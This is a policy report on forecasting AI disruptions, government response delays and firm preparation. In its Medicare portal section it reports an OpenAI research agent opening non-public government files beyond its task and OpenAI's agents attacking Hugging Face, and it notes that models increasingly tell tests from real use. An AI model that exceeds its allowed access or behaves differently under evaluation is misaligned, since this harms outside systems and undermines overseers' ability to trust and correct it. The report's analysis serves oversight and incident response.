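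Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, made the most exact forecast. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin measured how long open-weight models had taken to match closed ones and extrapolated to a single day. On that day, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier. The forecast is hard to judge because nearly every forecast of a single day is wrong, and without a range nobody can tell whether three months is more than the error Dborin should have expected.

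### When will an open model match Mythos?

Sentinel, a group that publishes forecasts about global risks, gave a range or probability in two forecasts quoted in a reader's comment on its blog. In April 2026, its forecasters' average estimate for when an open-source model would reach the level of Mythos was 15 December 2026, with a 90 percent range from 17 May 2026 to 29 May 2028. In July, they gave a 73 percent chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index by March 2027. They treated a score of 160 as the level of Anthropic's Fable.

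The reader asked whether the group had pushed its estimate back. It probably had not. If the event had a 50 percent chance of happening by 15 December, its chance by March must be higher. Depending on its shape, a smooth curve through the April dates gives roughly 60 to 70 percent by March 2027, close to the July figure. A Sentinel forecaster replied that the two were consistent, and added that Chinese firms would get there if current trends continued but might run short of chips. The two forecasts also covered slightly different events, since a closed Chinese model would count for the second but not the first.

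The April forecast's status in early December depends on what "Mythos-level" means. If K3.1 Pro was only 93 days behind closed models, it had matched ones released well after Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and this would be true even if the real lag were twice as long. So in general ability, the forecast event may have happened when Moonshot published the weights in early November, about six weeks before Sentinel's central date. But Epoch AI had recorded no such match by 26 November. There is also no independent evidence of a match in hacking, the skill that made Mythos alarming, and Moonshot had tried to make K3.1 Pro worse at it. The July forecast runs until March.

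Forecasts of open-weight capability also depend partly on how cautious a few companies will be about releasing their models. Sentinel reported that a Chinese open-source company was delaying the release of a model's weights for the first time because of cyber risks. A company could therefore have a model as good as Mythos months before anyone could download it.

### Forty actors with a small chance each

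Even a well-calibrated forecaster can be surprised regularly. Suppose 40 firms, research groups and lone programmers each have a 2 percent chance of causing a disruption in a given year, and that their chances are independent. The chance that none of them does is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 percent, so the chance of at least one disruption is

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55 percent.

A forecaster who looked at the 40 actors one at a time would give each a 2 percent chance of success. If exactly one succeeded that year, the forecaster's average Brier score would be about 0.02, which is excellent, even though the forecaster could not tell which one would succeed.

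RAND's question about Chinese models had the same structure. If eight firms each had an independent 4.4 percent chance of producing a top-three model, the chance that at least one would do so was 30 percent. A forecaster could have given the crowd's answer while thinking that DeepSeek in particular was very unlikely to produce one.

Real actors are not independent, because many depend on the same few frontier models, the same chips and the same published papers. A development that helps one therefore tends to help the rest. AutoGPT appeared about two weeks after GPT-4, which any other programmer could also have used. Suppose that in one year out of ten conditions are unusually good and each actor's chance is 11 percent, while in the other nine it is 1 percent. Each actor's long-run chance is still 2 percent. The table compares this case with independence and with two extremes.

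| How the actors' chances are related | At least one disruption in a year | Four or more in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 55% | 0.8% |
| One good year in ten | 40% | 6.6% |
| All succeed or fail together | 2% | 2% |
| Only one can succeed in any year | 80% | 0% |

In the second row, quiet years and years with several disruptions are both more common than under independence. This makes it harder for institutions to prepare, because a few calm years make the risk look smaller than it is, and then the same officials have to deal with four problems at once. Three of the five cases from 2022 to 2026 peaked between January and April 2026. Five cases are far too few to prove clustering, but the pattern fits correlated chances.

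Most disruptions do not rule each other out. For example, one programmer's success with a personal agent does not stop a firm from finding a flaw in a web browser. The last row could, however, apply to a race that only one firm can win, such as the race to be first to undercut the leaders on price.

Both the number of actors (40) and each one's chance of causing a surprise (2 percent) are unmeasured. If each actor's chance were 1 percent, the chance of at least one surprise would be 33 percent, assuming the actors are independent. At 5 percent each, it would be 87 percent. The calculation is useful mainly for distinguishing whether a surprise is likely from whether any particular actor is likely to cause it, two questions that people tend to merge.

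### How often technologies have jumped

A base rate, meaning how often something similar happened in the past, could replace some of these invented numbers. The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in older technologies, from pyramids to superconductors. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it last substantially updated in 2020, measures a jump by how many years early it came:

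size of jump = (new value − last value) / past yearly rate − years since the last value.

Suppose a measure had been growing by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention has now raised it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 38 trends. Twelve of them, or 32 percent, had at least one jump that equaled more than a century of progress at the previous rate and stood out clearly from the earlier trend. These jumps all came from ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the first intercontinental missile.

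Some of the ten were foreseeable. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for years before 1919, but they could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without stopping. The record speed then rose about fourfold at once. Grace argues that someone watching rockets in the 1950s could have predicted the missile's jump in the same way. In both cases, steady progress on one measure caused a sudden change in another once it passed a threshold. OpenClaw probably succeeded for a similar reason, since the models had been improving for years before a personal agent became reliable enough to be worth using.

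A jump did not guarantee lasting importance. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years, though it later laid the second telegraph cable. One person, Cyrus West Field, may have brought that cable forward by years, because he led all five attempts and kept raising money after the early failures. He had wealth and investors, so his case is closer to DeepSeek's than to a lone programmer's.

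Turning the study into a yearly probability for AI is difficult. The average trend had about 0.001 of these large, clear jumps a year, which gives 40 independent trends a 4 percent chance of at least one in a year. But many historical trends include long periods when almost nobody was trying to break the record. Counting by data point instead of by year, 1.4 percent of new data points were large, clear jumps, so 40 new data points would have a 43 percent chance of including at least one. AI developers set new records constantly, which is a reason to prefer the 43 percent figure, but they also measure progress in much smaller steps than pyramid builders did.

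The researchers also chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so they treat their frequencies as a loose upper bound. The size of a jump also depends on how one judges the earlier trend. Grace notes that the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a steady trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if one assumes that growth was already accelerating.

More importantly, the study counts only jumps much larger than the ones that trouble institutions. By the calculation least favourable to Amodei, DeepSeek's V3 was two or three times cheaper to train than expected. If training costs fall by a factor of two and a half each year, the model arrived about 9 to 14 months early. AI Impacts ignored any jump of less than ten years' progress. It found none that large even in image recognition in 2012, when the Toronto students won their contest, though it had only two earlier years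 of results for comparison. Even if very large jumps are extremely rare, smaller ones could still force a ministry to make a new plan every year.

### What to ask forecasters

RAND's October 2024 question was a good one because any Chinese organization could settle it, so forecasters did not have to guess which firm would. A public leaderboard determined the answer. In May 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked the narrower question of what score DeepSeek's best model would have on Artificial Analysis's index at the end of the year. An administrator later voided the question. Even with an answer, it would have been of little use for spotting the next surprise, because Moonshot had passed DeepSeek on the same index by that December.

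Tying a question to one index is also risky. R1 scored 60 when the May question opened. In September 2026 Xiaomi's far stronger model led all open-weight models but scored only 46, because Artificial Analysis had made the index harder. A question that runs for more than a few months should name the version of the index, or a fixed set of tasks that the tester promises to keep.

For hacking, forecasters might usefully ask whether any model with downloadable weights will finish AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, in at least three of ten attempts by a given date. Kimi K3 managed one in July 2026. This question avoids arguments about what "Mythos-level" means and doesn't depend on which company succeeds first. A separate question could cover closed models, so that forecasters don't mistake a delay in publishing weights for a delay in capability.

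Forecasters should give probabilities for several dates. A hospital given 10 percent by March, 50 percent by September and 80 percent by the following year can see how soon it might have to be ready and how long it might wait. Forecasters should also explain what their ranges cover. A reader of Sentinel's blog could not tell whether the figures in brackets after each probability covered the whole team's estimates or only the middle half. A range of 65 to 80 percent means nobody disagreed much if it covers every estimate, but half of the team could be well outside it if it covers only the middle half.

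The crowd on RAND's platform could also have used a rule for updating. One way is to decide in advance how much a given event would count. Suppose forecasters at 30 percent agree that a Chinese model matching o1 on published tests is three times as likely if a Chinese firm is going to reach the top three as it is otherwise. When such a model appears, they multiply the odds by three:

(0.30 / 0.70) × 3 ≈ 1.29, or a probability of about 56 percent.

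Their Brier score after R1's success would then have been 0.19 instead of 0.49. The factor of three is my guess, and anyone can pick one that improves the score in hindsight, so forecasters would have to write theirs down beforehand. A simpler rule would delete every forecast that its author has not confirmed within a week of a major release.

Sarma and colleagues add that officials have made little use of forecasts partly because they cannot tell from a probability alone whether any decision would change it. They recommend conditional questions. For example, a government considering tighter chip controls could ask how likely an open model is to pass the hacking test with the controls and without them. The answers would be hard to score because the government will follow only one of the two policies, but a large difference between the two estimates would at least show officials where to look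 for evidence.

Questions about how others react are the least developed, although reactions were the main surprise in three of the five cases. These questions can have thresholds too. For example, a forecaster could estimate the chance that shares in any American industry will fall at least four percentage points more than the Nasdaq 100 in a single day after an AI announcement. The trucking index did so on 12 February 2026, and a forecaster could have estimated this chance sensibly a month earlier without having heard of Algorhythm.

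## How quickly governments have responded, and what would shorten the delay

A government with a good forecast still has to decide how to respond and find a legal way to do it. The British academic David Collingridge described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can prevent a technology's harm only if they know the harm is coming and can still change the technology, and that both are seldom true at once. In his example, a British royal commission in the 1900s thought the worst problem with cars was dust from untarred roads. By the time smog and congestion were obvious, people had built whole cities around cars.

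*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that control gets harder in this "Collingridge dilemma" because groups form around a technology and acquire an interest in keeping it. With AI, this can happen within weeks. Kimi K3 was still new when more than 270 companies and organisations signed a letter against American limits on open models.

The American law professor Gary Marchant is known for a related idea, the "pacing problem". Technology speeds up while legislatures deadlock, regulators are slowed by their own procedures and courts take years. New problems then fall under rules written for older ones, or under no rules at all.

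The remedies for the two problems can conflict. A parliament that passed laws in a week would have no pacing problem, but it would often legislate before anyone knew what the harm was.

### From days to years

Government responses to AI releases have taken anywhere from days to years. The US Navy warned its members against using DeepSeek four days after R1's release, and New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT on their devices about five weeks after its release. The United States withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026, two months after the Mythos announcement. The EU did not have enforceable rules until 44 months after ChatGPT's release. The faster measures were narrower or did not last, so a quicker response does not necessarily show greater competence.

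Much of the delay can come after a law is passed, as with the AI Act. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which regulates developers of frontier models, in June 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq, although WXXI News reported that developers would have to register from November 2026. Illinois enacted a law on AI in hiring in August 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Such waits give companies time to comply, but legislators can shorten them. Illinois barred AI from providing therapy in August 2025, and that law took effect immediately.

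The EU can also move faster than the AI Act's history suggests. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's high-risk duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline, according to the National Law Review. It moved the duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, and banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. The ban followed within a year of the outcry that xAI's chatbot Grok caused the previous winter over sexualised images of real people. Legislators could attach the ban to a bill already in progress, which will not always be possible.

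The White House accord took even less time. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026, 75 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It needed no vote in Congress, and no court can enforce it. It also doesn't cover newcomers, since the signatories are six of the most closely watched companies in the world.

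### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was using to research medical spending opened non-public files on an Australian government website. The site publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI found evidence that the agent had read aggregate statistics and internal file names, but none that it had read patient records. The agent also used three other official sites, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said this use appeared entirely normal.

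Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI said it had not intended what its models did. The breach is much better evidence than Moltbook's posts that an AI system can itself be an unexpected actor.

In November the government presented almost 100 pages of emails and messages to parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct what happened. The table gives dates in Australian time, and its last row uses the date of the government's announcement.

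| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team records the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| The prime minister's office hears of it | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| The government tells the public | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

The usual figure for OpenAI's delay is 84 days, counted from 18 June in America to 10 September in Australia. In a single time zone, the delay is 83 days.

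OpenAI discovered the June breach of a Medicare portal only because the July attack on Hugging Face led it to review billions of past runs. It told Australia only after finishing its investigation, and later said it should have shared its early findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a post on a blog about AI incidents. Marles said Sam Altman did not mention the breach when they met in early September.

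The email went to an inbox for public tip-offs that the agency, Services Australia, checked once a day. Staff opened it on a Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and confirmed the weakness the following Tuesday. Australia's AI Safety Institute was among the bodies that heard nothing for nine days.

More than half of the 97 days between the breach and the announcement passed before OpenAI noticed anything, and faster legislation could not have shortened that period. The agent entered the portal 23 days before OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face. If OpenAI had spotted the first breach within a week, it would have had about two weeks' warning that its agents could break into outside systems, though nobody can know whether it would have changed its tests.

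Both of Marchant's kinds of gap appear here. Jose's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament they could currently decide for themselves whether to report such breaches. The criminal law also dates from a time when a person was behind every intrusion. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, published on HeadTopics, a site that reposts news, reports that the agent had broken no current law and that the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

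Australia's first response was fairly quick. On 10 November, two months after OpenAI's email, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. He announced legislation for 2027 and a regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. The plans include independent checks of frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). But the review remained unpublished, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the recommendations created no duty and set no start date.

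### Mandatory incident reports

A duty to report would mainly shorten the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email. New York's RAISE Act gives large developers 72 hours from the time they determine that an incident has occurred. A similar California law, which took effect in January 2026, allows 15 days for most incidents. Counted from 12 August, New York's deadline would have brought the email forward by 26 days and California's by 14. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before the discovery. The breach might not have qualified under either law, since both concentrate on catastrophic risks and Albanese called this incident minor.

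Counting a reporting deadline from discovery also gives a company a reason not to look hard for incidents. Australia may deal with this by requiring developers to maintain security controls and look for serious risks, two of six obligations listed in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

The review also recommended exploring legal protection for companies that report incidents and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because a regulator can learn from them before anyone is hurt. Yet the same review proposed considering a criminal offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. The AI researcher Toby Walsh supports criminal liability for executives because fines have little effect on such wealthy companies. A company that feared prosecution might not report the incidents the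 government most wants to know about, so the protection for early reports would have to be clear enough for the company's lawyers to rely on.

A report also has to reach someone who can act on it. A named recipient, on call at weekends, could have prevented most of the nine-day delay inside the Australian government. Appointing one would cost almost nothing and require no new law.

When the actor is unknown, a developer's duty to report helps only if the developer can see what its system is doing. OpenAI had records of its agent's runs, but Moonshot has none for a copy of Kimi K3 running on a stranger's server, and whoever runs that copy is unlikely to notify the authorities. The victim then has to notice the intrusion. Services Australia had not, and Albanese said investigators would look into why.

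### Triggers and temporary powers

Governments also lose time deciding. If a committee reviews its AI policy once a year, a new development waits six months on average before the committee discusses it. A government can shorten this wait by setting a trigger, which means agreeing in advance what it will do if a specified event occurs. AI companies already make "if-then" commitments of this kind. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, though most such measures remain voluntary.

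A government can set a trigger for action without knowing who the actor will be, provided the trigger is based on a capability and not a list of companies. But the test needs enough attempts and a suitable threshold to be reliable. Suppose a government will act once any open-weight model finishes The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, in at least three of ten attempts. The test would catch a model with a true success rate of 30 percent only about 62 percent of the time. With 40 attempts and a threshold of eight, it would catch that model nearly 95 percent of the time. A model with a true success rate of 10 percent would set off a false alarm in about 4 percent of cases, compared with 7 percent in the ten-attempt test. At the $85 a run that AISI reported for Claude Opus 4.6, 40 attempts would cost $3,400.

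More attempts don't help if the model behaves differently when tested, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A capability trigger would also have missed OpenClaw, because Steinberger added no new model, and Algorhythm, because it had little capability to test.

A trigger is of little use unless someone has the legal power to act on it. Regulators responded fastest where they already had that power, as Italy's privacy authority did when DeepSeek's app appeared. Australia's Department of Home Affairs can issue security advisories that government agencies must follow, and in 2026 it issued one about frontier models such as Claude Mythos. According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, the department told agencies to fix long-neglected basics and said they did not need the most advanced models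 to stay protected. This was probably good advice, but national auditors had already faulted agencies over some of the same basics. The department's power let it issue an order sooner, but did not necessarily make agencies comply sooner.

Broad standing powers are dangerous because a government can misuse them or apply them to the wrong threat. One safeguard is an expiry date on each measure. Let H be the harm that acting now would avert if the danger is real, and c the cost of acting if it is not. Acting now is worthwhile if the probability p that the danger is real satisfies

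p > c / (c + H).

If acting would save a net $60 million when the danger is real and cost $10 million when it is not, the government should act only if it thinks the danger is at least 14 percent likely. If an automatic expiry date cuts the cost of a mistake to $2 million, the threshold falls to about 3 percent. Collingridge similarly thought that people who cannot foresee a technology's effects should prefer decisions that are easy to correct.

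Expiry dates do not always keep emergency powers temporary. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran for more than 45 years, because renewal takes little more than a notice to Congress. Requiring legislators to vote for each renewal is a better safeguard. Temporary powers are also limited in reach, because they apply to an unknown actor only if it is within the government's jurisdiction or depends on a company that is.

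### Using the time before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, assumes that dangerous capabilities will spread. She argues that governments can follow the most advanced AI by watching the few firms able to afford the largest computing clusters, but that keeping a fixed capability, such as skill at hacking a power grid, away from criminals is much harder because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, so that inspectors would at first have to watch enrichment plants and eventually anyone with a large garden.

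Toner therefore recommends treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments can lengthen it by modestly delaying the spread of a capability or by forecasting the capability earlier. Let F be the notice that forecasters give before the capability reaches the frontier, L the time it then takes to become widely available, and R the time defenders need to put protection in place. The margin is

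F + L − R.

For hacking, AISI's December 2025 report gave about four months' notice of Mythos. If an open model follows six months after Mythos, hospitals would have ten months to prepare. If they need a year, they would be ready two months too late. Delaying the release of open weights by three months, or preparing hospitals three months faster, would leave a month to spare. Of the notice, the open-model lag and the preparation time, only the preparation time is largely within a government's own control, because shortening it doesn't require cooperation from laboratories abroad.

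This makes adaptation buffers one of the better ways to prepare for an unknown actor, because a hospital that has patched its software is safer whoever attacks it. But Toner warns that new techniques could suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no buffer, and that several threats might arrive together. She also excludes the risk of losing control of AI systems, the category the Medicare breach belongs in. The agent in that breach was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so an outsider was exposed before any release had started the buffer period.

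Some preparation has to be permanent, because the time between finding a flaw and attacking it is so short. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said this time had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours. His department's advisory describes a drop from days to hours, so the two figures probably measure different things. Either way, a defender who waits for an official warning will often be too late, while automatic updates could still help.

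*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling which AI systems people build and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and also blocks beneficial uses. It proposes intervening later in the chain that leads from a capability to serious harm instead. Society can discourage harmful use with measures such as criminal penalties, defend against attempts, or limit the damage when an attempt succeeds. A hospital, for example, can defend against attacks by keeping its software up to date, and limit the damage with paper procedures that let doctors keep working without computers.

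The expected damage is roughly the number of attempts, multiplied by the share that succeed and the average damage from each success. If separate measures cut each of these three factors by 30 percent, the total falls to 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent of the original, so no single measure has to be very good. Bernardi and colleagues want society to repeat a cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses and carrying them out, which shortens the delay before recovery. Neither the measures nor the cycle depends on knowing who the attacker is. This approach is harder to apply to a shock like the freight sell-off, where the damage came from investors' beliefs.

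### Slowing the leading laboratories

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first proposal and that Altman pledged to match it.

Embedded evaluators could shorten the time it takes to discover an incident if companies let them see internal runs. Discovery was the longest delay in the Medicare case. Slowing development could give governments more warning, depending on what developers behind the leaders do, but it wouldn't make governments respond faster.

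Suppose open models are six months behind the leaders, and the leaders pause for three months while the followers carry on. The leaders then reach the next dangerous capability three months later, but if the followers can develop it unaided, it reaches everyone else on the same date as before. Defenders lose three months of preparing with the leading models. If the followers depend heavily on copying, the pause delays them too, and defenders gain time. DeepSeek and Moonshot seem to have used both their own research and other firms' work, so the effect is probably in between. If the leaders already have a capability, their pause would not delay its spread.

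The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* accepts that AI carries immense risks but argues that the safety movement's proposals cannot meaningfully reduce them, just as a treaty did not stop the spread of nuclear weapons. But the treaty may well have slowed the spread, and a buffer only needs to provide a delay. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, and today there are nine. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a better objection in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were somewhat enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. An AI model that people can copy has no such bottleneck, though training the next one still takes a great many chips.

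### The costs of acting fast

Legislatures can act very quickly after a shock. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the attacks of September 2001. The government later used one section of it to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls. In 2015, nearly fourteen years after the law passed, a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised this. Congress ended the programme that year, and the section lapsed in 2020 because it had an expiry date.

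A regulator with only a week to write a rule will also probably turn to the large AI companies, since they have the data and the staff to answer. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents. They may well mean it, but a small competitor would find it harder to afford the lawyers and engineers that reporting requires. Leading firms raise a similar suspicion when they propose a slowdown, because it could help them keep their lead.

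Hospitals, small software firms and members of the public usually need more time to organise a reply. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling reread Collingridge's work with accountability, public engagement and the role of experts in mind. From that point of view, slow deliberation is partly a way to find out what officials and companies have missed.

These objections are strong reasons against sudden bans and broad emergency powers, but much weaker ones against incident reports, a staffed contact point or better hospital security. A mistake with one of these latter measures wastes money but is fairly easy to reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly ask for stronger justification the more extraordinary an intervention is.

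Even a modest rule can be fitted too closely to the most recent incident. Australia's proposals respond to a case in which a large American company's agent misbehaved, the company's records showed what had happened, and its security team eventually sent an email about it. The next agent inside a government website may run on an open-weight model that somebody downloaded, with no company keeping records of what it does.

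## How firms can plan for a change they cannot date

If a firm needs longer to prepare than the warning time, it has to start before there is a clear sign. The warning time was not much more than eight months in any of the five cases. A firm that needed a year to prepare would have been months late every time, even if it had noticed the first public sign on the day it appeared.

Whether early preparation is worth the money depends on how likely the disruption is. Let c be the yearly cost of preparing, U the loss if the firm is unprepared, L the loss if it is prepared, and p the chance of a disruption in a given year. Preparing pays if

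p > c / (U − L).

Suppose preparation costs $2 million a year, and a disruption costs $30 million unprepared and $10 million prepared. Preparation saves $20 million per disruption, so the threshold for preparing is a yearly risk of 2 / 20, or 10 percent. The firm therefore has to judge whether to expect a disruption more than once in ten years, but it doesn't need to know when one will happen or who will cause it. In the earlier example, 40 independent actors each have a 2 percent chance of causing a surprise in a year. If one surprise in four would hit this firm, its yearly risk is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18 percent, so it should prepare.

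The rule uses averages, so its probability threshold is too high for a firm that would go bankrupt if it lost $30 million. Such a firm should prepare at a lower probability, for the same reason that people insure their houses.

Preparation also goes out of date. If AI changes so quickly that the firm's plans give only half the intended protection on average, the saving falls to $10 million and the threshold rises to 20 percent. If a single payment of $2 million fully protected the firm for five years, the threshold would be only about 2 percent. Some preparation is useful even without a disruption. If preparing saves the firm $1.5 million in an ordinary year, the net cost is $500,000 and the threshold falls to 2.5 percent.

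A firm can also prepare in stages. Suppose it spends $400,000 a year on a tested plan that lets it finish preparing within three months, and pays the remaining $1.6 million only when it sees a threat coming. Suppose also that it gets enough warning in half of all disruptions and loses the full $30 million in the other half. The table gives the average yearly cost of each choice in millions of dollars.

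| Yearly chance of a disruption | No preparation | Full preparation | Stages | Stages, with a false alarm every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 20% | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 5.4 |

Preparing fully is cheapest when a disruption is likely, and preparing in stages is usually cheapest when it is less likely. But preparing in stages only saves money if the firm rarely mistakes a scare for a real threat. With a false alarm every two years, either preparing fully or not preparing at all is always cheaper than preparing in stages.

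### A much cheaper rival

A firm's contracts largely determine how quickly a cheaper rival can hurt it. Chegg's monthly subscribers could nearly all leave within weeks. If a firm's customers have yearly contracts that expire evenly through the year, only a quarter of them can leave in the first three months. The firm can use that time to cut prices or change the product, though new customers can choose the rival immediately.

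Sometimes a software seller's new low-cost rival is its own customer, who builds a replacement. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), reports that 32 percent of respondents' organizations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI coding agents. Among technology companies, the figure was 41 percent. Organizations count even if they declined only one small feature, so the survey does not show how much revenue sellers lost. Sellers can learn more by asking customers who cancel whether they have built a replacement, and the answers may give them a warning that outsiders don't have.

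### A supplier that withdraws its model

Cursor is a popular coding tool that lets programmers choose among AI models from several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2026 SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, bought Cursor for $60 billion. Two weeks after the purchase closed, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to stop supplying its models on 12 November, giving 76 days' notice. OpenAI said it was withdrawing because Musk's companies had broken its terms before. It also had a commercial motive, because it sells a competing coding agent, Codex. The market-research firm IDC, in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), describes the withdrawal as using access to models to compete.

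The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended access when the deadline arrived, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. OpenAI did not explain its change of mind, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*.

Attentive customers had more than 76 days' warning, since Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX and Cursor had tentatively agreed to merge in late April. The sale to an OpenAI competitor gave customers good reason to ask whether OpenAI would keep supplying Cursor with models. But the notice period covered only existing models. OpenAI said in August that Cursor would get no future ones, and it began rolling out its new flagship, Astra, the following week.

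Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, said OpenAI's models served about 5 percent of Cursor's user traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). He had an interest in playing down the loss of those models, and an average is a poor guide to the effect on a team that used only them. Programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) points out that this would not have covered autocomplete or background agents.

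A firm can prepare by regularly trying a second supplier's model on its own work. Suppose switching takes four months without such trials and two weeks with them. OpenAI's 76 days' notice would then be enough only for a firm that had run the trials. Anthropic gave OpenClaw's developer only about a day's notice of its price change, so a firm that cannot tolerate any interruption needs a backup already connected. An open-weight model on the firm's own servers is the safest backup against withdrawal, though it may be weaker.

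The reversal also shows the value of preparing in stages. A team that abandoned Cursor in September would have gone through a full switch to avoid a cutoff that never came. Only testing an alternative would have taken little time or money, and the team could still use the results in the next dispute.

### An attack made easier by AI

Waiting for a warning works worst against hacking, because the first sign may be the attack itself. An open-weight model can already turn Firefox's published fixes into exploits, so a company that takes a month to install updates may be exposed for a month after each fix becomes public. Few budget committees can approve new defences in that time.

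Much of the preparation is useful anyway. Automatic updates also stop attackers who don't use AI, and backups help after a fire or an employee's mistake. If these benefits bring the threshold for preparing down to 2.5 percent, a company that already puts its yearly risk of a serious attack at 5 percent should prepare without trying to predict how much AI will add. Backups need upkeep, though, because a company that has never practised restoring its data may discover during an attack that it can't.

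### Klarna and the cost of going too far

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, stopped hiring anyone but engineers in December 2023 so that AI could replace some of its labour, according to EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*. Klarna said its assistant, built on OpenAI's technology, handled two-thirds of customer-service requests and did the work of 700 full-time agents. It expected the assistant to improve its profit by $40 million in 2024. Klarna was preparing to go public, so it had a strong interest in looking efficient.

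By December 2024 Klarna's own workforce had fallen by 22 percent to 3,500, mostly because the company did not replace people who left, according to Fortune (2024). In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna was recruiting people for customer service again. He admitted that the company had given cost too much weight and that the result was "lower quality", according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*.

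heise online's *After AI offensive* points out that Klarna still had several thousand human customer-service agents, employed through outside firms. The new recruits were part of a trial to replace those outside agents. Klarna also kept using its AI assistant. In November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million, according to CXM (2025). The common account that Klarna replaced its customer-service staff with AI and had to hire them back is therefore wrong.

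Payment Expert (2025) reports that Klarna's revenue grew by 108 percent in three years while its operating expenses grew by only 2 percent, though it was still making a loss. Klarna also says that its revenue per employee tripled, which would mean that its workforce shrank by about 30 percent over the same period. These figures are consistent with a large benefit from AI, but they do not separate it from the benefit of scale, since lending to more shoppers does not require proportionally more staff.

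The claimed saving is also small beside what poor service could cost. Klarna's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $903 million, or about $3.6 billion a year at that pace. The $60 million saving is about 1.7 percent of that. If worse service drove away customers who brought in 5 percent of revenue, Klarna could easily lose more profit than it had saved. There is no public figure for how many customers it lost, if any.

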